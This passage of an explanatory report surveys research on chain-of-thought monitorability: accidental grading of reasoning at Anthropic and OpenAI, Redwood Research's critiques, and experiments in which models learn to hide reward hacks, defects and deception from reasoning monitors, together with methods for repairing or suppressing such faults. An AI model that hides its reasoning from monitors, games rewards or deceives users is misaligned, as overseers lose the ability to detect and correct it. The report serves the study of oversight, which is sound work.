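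Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. Two of its tests bear on this, though neither settles it. In the first, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so its choice of words probably did not contain hidden useful information. The test cannot detect a plan that the model left out of its written reasoning altogether.

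In the other test, the model must complete a side task without revealing it. In cases with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. One of those earlier models, Opus 4.6, had been through the same faulty training, so the error alone probably does not explain the increase.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but they were concentrated near the end of training, where they might have had more influence on the finished model. The older Claude Opus 4 had also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

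Redwood thinks the larger error would have been easy to find. Reasoning appeared in 8% of the examples the graders received, so someone who knew what to look for and read 100 of them at random would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing none. A company could also test automatically whether reasoning affects scores by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checking whether the scores change. By Redwood's admittedly speculative estimate, a process that would catch most faulty tasks before training would take one person a couple of weeks.

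The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded reasoning automatically, ran it on past training, and found that OpenAI had made the mistake too. The mistake affected several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of attempts.

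### What OpenAI's investigation can rule out

OpenAI investigated whether this had damaged the models' monitorability and found no clear sign that it had. It shared a draft with Redwood Research, whose criticisms led it to add important details before publication. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the conclusion but explains why the evidence does not rule out a serious effect.

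OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Any effect was therefore too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But Redwood estimated that this variation could easily be about 3%, so the comparison would not detect a grader that changed its verdict in 1% of cases because of the reasoning.

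OpenAI also measured monitorability directly and found that it stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research accepts that these results rule out a large, easily measured effect, but they do not rule out the loss of something the model mentioned only rarely. Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the attempts where the grader sees its reasoning, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. Out of every million attempts, the grader would see the reasoning in 15,000 and penalize 15. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn never to mention the goal again while the rest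 of its reasoning stayed the same, leaving its monitorability score unchanged.

Even fifteen attempts in a million can amount to a lot of training, because companies train their leading models on an enormous scale. Redwood guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens in total. If the graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of this and it changed their verdict in 1% of those cases, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been affected. Redwood suspects that even a tiny fraction of a leading model's training could exceed the total in almost all published experiments on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real amount but treats it as a trade secret.

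OpenAI partly answers this in its investigation with further experiments, deliberately grading the reasoning and looking for changes. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had, and the reasoning did not change substantially in the ways OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI chose, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. However, rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear faster or slower than a confident tone does, and Redwood would like experiments that target such admissions.

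Redwood's reviewer writes that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the grading taught these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly alarming. Even if it did, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal any plan to do damage when they tried to carry it out. The main loss would be early evidence that a model had bad goals.

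These estimates also depend on trusting OpenAI, which supports some of its claims with evidence it has not shared. According to the review, a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favourable evidence would have no reason to be convinced.

### What companies allow

The three companies have adopted similar policies. Anthropic does not train its models against any monitor that reads their reasoning or activations, apart from the error and one deliberate exception. When it trains a new model on examples written by older ones, it may first filter them using a program with access to the reasoning. Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and Google urges other companies to keep reasoning transparent too. OpenAI's 2025 recommendation has the weakest wording, since it objects only to strong pressure.

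*The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi's earlier commentary on OpenAI's experiment, gave the practice its nickname. It argues that developers should train only on a model's output and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour, because the model will learn to defeat the detector just when they need it most.

Companies can still use a monitor in several ways under these policies. They can fix the flawed task that it reveals, as OpenAI did with the early exit. This is much safer than a penalty because it removes the reward for the hack, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. But Baker and colleagues point out that fixing tasks this way still favours concealment very slightly. If developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds in the reasoning, the hacks that still earn rewards are the ones missing from the reasoning. They had found no evidence of this effect in practice.

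Anthropic also tries to remove the incentive to hide unwanted behaviour. When early users of Mythos Preview inside the company saw it take reckless actions, such as giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise those actions. These tasks give no reward for completing any other work. This removes T from the earlier formula, so the model has nothing to gain from hiding the same behaviour.

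Developers may also want to shape written reasoning for reasons unrelated to cheating. If they show it to users, it has to follow the same content rules as an answer. OpenAI suggests leaving the original reasoning alone and having a separate model summarise it for users. The pressure to reduce costs is harder to avoid. Penalising long reasoning makes a model cheaper to run, but could also move some of its reasoning out of the text and into its activations. Baker and colleagues had not seen this happen but were watching for it.

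Training can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. Grading only the final output can change the reasoning too, an effect known as spillover, because the same weights produce both. Models can also inherit reasoning habits from earlier models. Anthropic starts training each new Claude model on reasoning from earlier ones, a lineage that includes models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

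Redwood thinks these influences plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, makes a similar guess about Anthropic. He thinks that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but that accidental grading is not the main cause. Claude does not strongly separate its reasoning from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training that improves the answers may polish the reasoning too.

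An experiment by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a KL penalty may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. This penalty is a common addition to training that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The researchers told open models about flaws in a coding task and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The reasoning matched the hacking in a run without the penalty but not in a run with it. The comparison covers only two runs, but neither involved a monitor, and the same kind of penalty is used in the method described earlier that trains a model's actions while holding its thinking close to the original.

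## When a penalty changes the computation and when only the words

OpenAI's penalized agent hid nearly all of its cheating, the model in Google's run hid much less, and the models whose reasoning OpenAI accidentally graded showed no clear change. In 2026, Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah proposed a way to predict before training which of these results a penalty will produce.

### Conflicting, orthogonal and aligned rewards

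Their framework splits the reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final answer or action, such as whether the tests pass. The reasoning reward depends only on the written reasoning, such as whether a monitor flags it. A model has to do the computation that produces a good output to earn the output reward, so that reward shapes the computation, while the reasoning reward shapes the words. The framework assumes that the words accurately describe the computation when training begins, because current models reason in human language and usually write down the critical steps of a hard problem.

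A reward on reasoning conflicts with a reward on output if no text that earns the first can describe the computation needed to earn the second. Suppose the coding agent can pass its tests only by skipping them, and a monitor penalizes any talk of hacking. The agent loses the reasoning reward if it describes this plan honestly, and the output reward if it abandons the plan. To earn both, it has to skip the tests and write about something else.

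Rewards are orthogonal if some text earns the reasoning reward and also describes the required computation. A rule that the agent must reason in capital letters is orthogonal to passing the tests, since the agent can write "I WILL SKIP THE FAILING TESTS", which obeys the rule and still lets the monitor see the plan. Rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text forces the model to do computation that improves its output. A grader that rewards each sound step in a derivation does this, because a model that writes only sound steps is more likely to reach the right answer.

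The same penalty can fall into different categories on different tasks. If the developer repairs the checker so that a skipped test counts as a failure, the agent earns the output reward by building the missing component, which it can describe openly. The penalty for mentioning hacking then no longer conflicts with the output reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions in two settings. In one, a model follows a sequence of coin flips and reports the final state, while a monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, a model puts a backdoor (a deliberate hidden weakness) into a program, while a monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. One conflicting reward, a length penalty on the coin task, led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking.

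Conflicting rewards were also significantly harder to optimize. Models start with a strong tendency to write down what they are doing, and breaking it takes a lot of optimization pressure. This may be why some earlier experiments with penalties found no obfuscation. Companies train their leading models for much longer, though, which may be enough to overcome this tendency.

The categories are harder to apply when an honest solution exists but the model may not find it. In the basic programming problems from the last section, honest work could have earned the full reward, so strictly speaking the rewards did not conflict. Yet the open models hid their hacks. The outcome seems to depend on which solution the model can easily reach, and a developer may not know that in advance.

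The framework also deals mainly with computation that depends on the written reasoning. In one informal experiment, a researcher rewarded a model for claiming larger reimbursements but penalized any written plan to overstate its spending. The model learned to inflate the numbers while writing innocent reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the researcher deleted the reasoning. The behaviour did not depend on the text, so penalizing the text did not prevent it. The researcher had not managed to produce a behaviour that needed written planning and survived the penalty.

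### Spillover from the output to the reasoning

In practice, penalizing words in a model's output can also change the words in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles about which objects set off a detector. The model reasoned, answered and briefly explained its answer. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the explanation and did not grade the reasoning. In some runs the word disappeared from the reasoning too, even though the puzzles were about a detector.

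They then gave the model a task it could not solve honestly. It had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the number to a checking program, but the researchers had altered the expected answer. The model could succeed only by changing the program or by reading the answer stored in it under the name GROUND_TRUTH. After they penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost never appeared in the reasoning. The model still read the stored answer and succeeded as often as before.

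A missing phrase might only mean that the model had switched to a synonym, so the researchers replaced the word-based penalty with a second model that judged whether the output mentioned reading the checking program. This judge saw neither the reasoning nor the commands. Such mentions still became less common in both the reasoning and the output, and the model often read the program and wrote in the same turn that it could not. These runs succeeded 11 percentage points less often than runs without the penalty. A run four times as long reached a success rate of 87%, with very few such mentions left in the reasoning, so the lower rate may have reflected short training.

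One likely cause of spillover is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. Another is that the output depends on the reasoning that precedes it. If the reasoning avoids a subject, the output is more likely to avoid it too, and training then reinforces both.

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposed remedy uses two models, a "mind" that writes the reasoning and a "face" that writes the output. In the detector puzzles, a simplified version sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. The two models don't share weights, but the face still reads the mind's reasoning, so the second cause remains. Another suggestion is to give the reasoning and the output separate vocabularies.

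### When the reward itself is wrong

Written reasoning can stop matching a model's behaviour even if no one penalizes any words. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks whose reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the model was told to answer within a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it compared two responses that people had liked equally and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it was told to write a correct program but was rewarded only if the program passed some tests and failed others.

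The models learned what the reward favoured. They exceeded the word limit every time, preferred Gemini at least 93% of the time, and wrote programs with the rewarded kind of fault in 59% to 67% of attempts. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases on average. On the word-limit task, a model would reason about staying within the limit and then write up to three times that length.

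No reward applied to the reasoning here, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with. Most likely, the new behaviour never needed reasoning. A model can write too much, or favour one company's response, without planning to, so training changed its behaviour without changing how it described the task. The programming results fit this explanation only in part. When the reasoning contained a draft of the program, the monitor could often detect the fault, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

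Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that does not require the developer to know what is wrong with the reward. They showed another language model a selection of outputs from the first training run, with their scores, and had it guess what the reward favoured. It made eight guesses, and they picked the one that most increased an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. They then restarted training with this description in half of the prompts, and trained the model to write the reasoning and output it had produced with the description when the description was absent.

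The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The average hacking rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mostly made the hacking explicit. The method also caused false alarms. When the researchers applied it to models with a correct reward on the comparison task, the monitor flagged many of them for explicitly aiming at a tie.

### Learning to hide from documents

A model can learn to obfuscate its reasoning without reinforcement learning. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026), in *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation*, fine-tuned eight models on invented documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers. They then made two versions of each model. One was trained on more documents of the same kind, and the other on documents about a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for deception and has the model shut down if it finds any.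 None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

When the product had a defect, the rate of undetected deception in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was 3.1% without the documents about the monitor and 50.9% with them. The rate rose in all eight models. The reasoning that escaped detection tended to discuss in general terms what to tell the customer, without mentioning the defect.

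One reader of the results suggested a more innocent explanation. The invented documents told the models not to reveal internal information to outsiders, and a model that believes outsiders can read its reasoning might apply the same rule there. Haskins and colleagues are unsure how much of the effect is reasoning about the monitor and how much is a simpler habit of avoiding certain concepts. But the models were still using their reasoning. The version of gpt-oss-120b that knew about the monitor deceived customers in 16.6% of all cases when it had to answer without reasoning, and deceived them undetected in 25.7% when it could reason.

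Hiding was harder when the task needed written planning. In a test where models had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials, knowledge of the monitor reduced detection of the theft by only 7.4%. Models that were better at following rules about the form of their reasoning were also better at hiding (correlation of 0.80 across eight models). This gives some support to OpenAI's concern about such control, which has grown sharply in GPT-6 Astra. The documents were far more concentrated than anything a model would meet in ordinary training, so the experiment shows that such hiding can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

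### Penalties on length

The effect of a length penalty on accuracy depends on how strong the penalty is. According to *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), shorter attempts are often more likely to be correct early in training, so some of the length is waste. That link weakens as training continues, and a stronger penalty lowers accuracy more for the same reduction in length. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that under a harsh setting, responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell from about 55% to below 35%. Under a moderate setting, responses shrank to about 2,600 tokens and accuracy rose above 65%.

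Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how shortening affects monitorability. They trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions and penalized length only when every attempt at a question was correct. Attempts up to the median length were not penalized. Above the median, the penalty rose steadily, reaching the full reward for the longest attempt. For example, if the median was 1,000 tokens and the maximum 2,000, an attempt of 1,500 tokens would lose half its reward.

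A judge model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could follow it. The monitorability score combines the two ratings.

| Benchmark | Monitorability before | Monitorability after 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 78.6% | 75.5% |
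| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 77.9% | 58.8% |

The 19-point drop on AIME is a large loss of capability for a penalty that applied only to questions the model had already mastered.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* tested models on multiple-choice questions with a hint at one answer, after penalizing them for long answers to mathematics problems. Among models that switched to the hinted answer, those with shorter reasoning were more likely to say they had relied on the hint. This is compatible with the finding above, though it looks like the opposite, because a model can leave out many steps in a short text and still admit to using a hint. An earlier paper had found that length penalties made such admissions rarer, but it counted any mention of the hint, even when the model said it would ignore the hint.

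The penalized model also took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a long text, the original model checked each word and was right 94% of the time. After the penalty, it sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and its accuracy fell to 84%.

Researchers disagree about whether length penalties make deliberate concealment more likely. A model that has to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose them to avoid suspicion, but a longer text has more room for a hidden code.

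### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also be able to reverse the damage. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. The quantity they try to increase is called mutual information, and measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the reward for one attempt is

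r = (1/|o|) × [ln p(o | x, z) − ln((1/n) Σ p(o | x, zₖ))],

where |o| is the length of the output, p(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives to the output after that reasoning, and the sum covers the reasoning from all n attempts at the same prompt. In words, the reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from a typical attempt.

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts, and "skip the tests" is a single token. In one attempt it writes that it will skip them, which makes skipping 80% likely. After the reasoning in the other three, skipping is 20% likely. The average across the four is 35%, so the reward for the first attempt is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four attempts contained the same vague remarks about debugging, and skipping was 50% likely after each, the reward would be zero. This reward doesn't use a monitor,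 so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The training also treats the most informative quarter of attempts as equally good, which puts more of the pressure on the least informative ones.

A model could cheat by inventing a private code, for instance by always writing "let me check the counter" before it empties a test. The reasoning would then predict the output perfectly and tell a reader nothing. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model may change what it does after any given piece of reasoning:

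D = Σ [p(o | x, z) − p₀(o | x, z)]² / p₀(o | x, z) ≤ ε,

where p₀ is the original model's probability and the sum covers the possible outputs. Imagine that a certain text originally led to honest work 90% of the time and to skipping 10% of the time. A shift to 80% and 20% gives D = 0.11, while a shift to 50% and 50% gives 1.78. With ε at 0.4, the value in the main coding experiment, the first change is allowed and the second is not.

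The limit leaves the model two ways to earn more reward. It can reveal its strategy, behaving as before but writing reasoning that shows what it is doing, or replace the strategy, writing different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The reward does not favour either.

To test the method, the researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass two visible tests on simple programming problems without triggering a monitor. A solution counted as a hack if it passed those tests but failed a hidden one. They then trained this model further with the new reward and no reward for solving the problems.

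| Model | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | Honest attempts it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, no limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85 to about 17 per 100 attempts. The monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, so the improvement came mainly from replacement. Without the limit, hacking was even rarer, but more than two-thirds of the programs were simply wrong.

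A further test shows that the written reasoning did affect the programs here. When the unrepaired model wrote code from the repaired model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% from its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% when it wrote both the reasoning and the code, so nearly all of the improvement came through the written reasoning.

They also repaired a copy of the model that had learned to hide product defects from documents. Before the repair, it denied the defect in 55.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, it denied the defect in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of denials. The version without the limit did better in this experiment, with no denials.

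On the model with shortened reasoning, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME it recovered only 24%, and accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2%, far below the original 77.9%. The size of the recovery on science questions is uncertain because 56% implies a score of about 3.66, but a separate comparison in the same paper lists 3.465 for what appears to be the same setting, slightly below the shortened model's 3.480.

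### Leaving the reasoning alone or shaping it

OpenAI's policy is still to avoid grading written reasoning. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reasoning as a private space where no thought is punished, so the model has no incentive to hide any. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found that training on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, though very hard tasks brought almost no gain.

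A developer who follows this policy can still make monitoring more effective. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but takes more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it did anything "sketchy", also helps. Most of the useful information appears in the reasoning the model writes before each answer rather than in the answer itself.

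The argument for shaping the reasoning is that every developer already influences it. Graded outputs, length penalties and documents about monitors all change it, usually without anyone checking how. If so, a deliberate correction at the end of training may be safer than trusting that these influences did no harm.

The risk depends on what the correction rewards. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to make models explain how an addition to the prompt, such as a hint or a pressure to deceive, affected their answers. Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and in 26 of them on a more cautious score. But one method gives 4 points for a deceptive answer that the reasoning openly attributes to the pressure, and none for an honest answer with no sign of deception. This gives the model an incentive to deceive and admit it in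 its reasoning. Fu and colleagues did not test whether their models could still conceal their reasoning when told to.

The mutual-information reward avoids this problem because it does not target any particular behaviour. It requires some change to the rule against training on reasoning, but not to the rule against training on a monitor. So far, the evidence that it repairs reasoning comes from models that researchers deliberately damaged. They have not shown that it works on faults that arise naturally in stronger agents, or that the repair lasts through further training.

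The formula is also limited because it rewards reasoning only for distinguishing one attempt from the others. If the coding agent skipped its tests in every attempt, whatever it had written beforehand, an admission would not help predict the skipping, so the reward would give the agent no reason to include one. The agent could instead earn the reward by describing details that do vary, such as how it names its functions. The written reasoning may therefore omit habits that the model never departs from, which are the kind of fault a developer would most want to find.

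## Training the behaviour away and testing whether it returns

A developer can also train the model by grading only what it does, not the reasoning it writes. The coding agent would be rewarded for building the missing component and lose the reward if it skipped tests, whatever it wrote beforehand. Hiding a plan would then earn no extra reward unless the agent could also hide the act. But this training might teach only a shallow habit, which later training could undo.

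He and colleagues tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show one fault so they can test remedies. They trained a fault into models, removed it by several methods, and then tried to bring it back.

### Two models trained to misbehave

The narrow-trigger organism cheats only when its prompt contains a hint. He and colleagues took 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and added a hint naming a wrong option to 80% of them. The hint could be a piece of grading code, a metadata field, a note from the system, or a claim that an expert had endorsed the answer. In the training text, the reasoning starts normally, is interrupted by a remark about the hint and a decision to follow it, resumes as if there had been no interruption, and ends with the hinted answer.

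The broad-trigger organism has no such cue. It was trained on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling a bored user to try expired medications. Researchers call this spread from one bad behaviour to general misconduct "emergent misalignment". GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated 29.5% of the organism's answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

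The main measure for the cheating model is the exploit rate. This is how often adding a hint makes the model switch to the hinted option, counting only questions it answers correctly without a hint.

### The standard remedies

For supervised fine-tuning, He and colleagues gave the cheating model 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.

Gradient ascent works in the opposite direction, making the example text less likely, but it doesn't teach the model what to write instead. He and colleagues applied it to the cheating examples and trained normally on examples without hints to preserve the model's other abilities.

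GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning that favours attempts scoring above their group's average. For an attempt with reward r, the size of the adjustment depends on the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The right answer earned +1 and the hinted answer −1, and nothing depended on the written reasoning.

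### Practising recovery from a bad start

He and colleagues suspected that these methods mostly change how a response begins. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens, so a model that has already started to misbehave may carry on. Once GRPO has partly worked, nearly all the model's attempts begin well, so it gets little practice at correcting itself after a bad start.

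Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), supplies that practice:

1. Before training, the faulty model answers each prompt 50 times, and the researchers store the responses in which it misbehaves.
2. During training, they cut a stored response at a random point, within the first 256 tokens for the hint task and the first 40 for the open questions.
3. The model in training continues several times from the cut. It also answers the original prompt several times from the beginning.
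4. A checker or judge scores only the new text.
5. The GRPO formula compares each score with the others from the same starting point, and training adjusts only the tokens that the model has just written.

Suppose a stored response breaks off after "the hint says E, I should go with that". One of four continuations recovers and gives the right answer, and the other three answer E. The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of 1.73. All four attempts from the original prompt are correct. Pooling the eight attempts would raise the average to 0.25 and give the recovery an advantage of only 0.77, the same as each of the easy successes. Comparing attempts only with others from the same starting point keeps the training focused on the recovery.

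The table gives averages over three training runs for each method. "Prefix imitation" uses PEARL's cut responses but has the model imitate a fixed change of mind followed by the correct solution.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: correct, no hint | Correct, with hint | Exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: correct, no hint | Correct, with hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
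| Trained to cheat | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Prefix imitation | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

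Fine-tuning alone removed most of the cheating. PEARL removed more and kept the highest accuracy, though no method restored Qwen3-4B to its original accuracy of 53.8%. Prefix imitation did worse than PEARL on both models, so exposing a model to bad beginnings is not enough. The model seems to benefit from generating its own recoveries from them.

Gradient ascent gave the lowest exploit rate on Qwen3-4B, but the model answered almost every hinted question incorrectly. It had stopped following the hints without learning to solve the problems.

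Plain GRPO failed on the same model, probably because too few attempts were right. The cheating model got only about 10% of the hinted questions right. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 66% of groups of four (0.9⁴) would contain no right answer. If all four attempts chose the hinted option, GRPO would have no difference in scores to learn from. The scoring could make things worse, because GRPO gave −0.2 to a wrong answer other than the hinted one, so in a group without a right answer it favoured other wrong answers over the hinted one. PEARL discarded such attempts. But GPT-OSS-20B started at only 14% and did not collapse, so a shortage of right answers can't be the whole explanation.

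He and colleagues also checked whether the models still reasoned their way to the hinted answer before writing the right one. A judge read the reasoning for 30 questions with the final line removed. In the cheating model, the reasoning still pointed to the hinted option in 33% of the responses that ended correctly. After every suppression method, this fell to 7% or less. This shows only that the written reasoning and the answer agree.

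### Training the fault back in

To test durability, He and colleagues retrained the repaired models on the original cheating examples. They also tried training on 6,000 unrelated mathematics and programming examples, similar to what a customer might use. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
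|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate of cheating regardless of which method had suppressed it, though PEARL's rate stayed low. A developer who tests a model only before customizing it would miss this increase.

On Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned and PEARL models both cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the fine-tuned model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He et al. attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, which target the hint directly.

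The unrelated training unexpectedly helped the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had damaged, cutting its exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and doubling its accuracy without hints to 50.8%. Ordinary reasoning examples can evidently suppress this fault on their own, so the low rates for Qwen3-4B after unrelated training are weak evidence about which method's effect lasts.

For the broad fault, the researchers used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6, because they could not write examples aimed at a cue. GRPO and PEARL both began with a brief round of fine-tuning in this experiment, and GPT-4o-mini scored the attempts during reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-OSS-20B before and after the researchers trained it on insecure code again.

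| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never given the fault | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

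After PEARL, the model resisted the insecure code far better than the original model. The brief fine-tuning did not help here. Without it, GRPO left 0.25% of answers misaligned and PEARL left 0.13%. Unrelated training did not bring the misalignment back under any of the methods tested.

PEARL's advantage could have come from using up to three times as many attempts per prompt, or from fitting the particular judge that scored it. He et al. therefore gave GRPO the same number of attempts. After further training on 18,000 insecure examples, the GRPO model produced 1.5% misaligned answers, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. Three other judges also rated PEARL's model the least misaligned after this training.

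The hint experiment used the same four families of hint in its training and test questions, so it did not test whether a repaired model would ignore a new kind of hint, which matters for Soares's argument.

### Why a fault without a cue is harder to remove

After training on 2,000 of the original bad examples, the fine-tuned model had regained half of its hint-following but only a quarter of its misaligned answers. These return rates alone do not suggest that the broad misalignment is harder to remove than the hint-following. Removing it is difficult because the training examples are hard to choose and the result is hard to check.

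When a specific cue triggers a fault, a developer can write examples of that situation with the right responses. Otherwise, the developer has to show good behaviour in some situations and hope it carries over to the rest. Training the model to imitate 500 safe answers mostly teaches it about questions like those 500. PEARL exposes the model to many different beginnings of bad answers, which may be why its lead was larger on the broad fault.

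A fault that seems to be gone may still appear in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, under 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it had to answer inside a Python template. In another mixture, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

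Further training on harmless examples made misaligned answers rarer but did not eliminate them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. After that, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python template, it gave them about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

These models seem to have learned to misbehave in certain contexts. Harmless conversations do little to correct this because they rarely include those contexts. The eight main questions that He and colleagues used to test for the broad fault don't include those contexts either, so a conditional fault might remain despite PEARL's very low rates. Similarly, a coding agent could stop skipping tests in every project its developer checks but still skip them in a project with an unusual layout.

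### Penalizing or discarding hacks during training

A developer who expects a fault can try to stop the model from learning it. *Steering RL Training* (Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, December 2025) compared ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B. The model solved programming problems without written reasoning, and a flaw in the grader let it replace the real tests with a test function of its own. It almost never tried this before training. After 80 to 100 training steps it had learned to do it in every run, and it ended up doing it 79% of the time.

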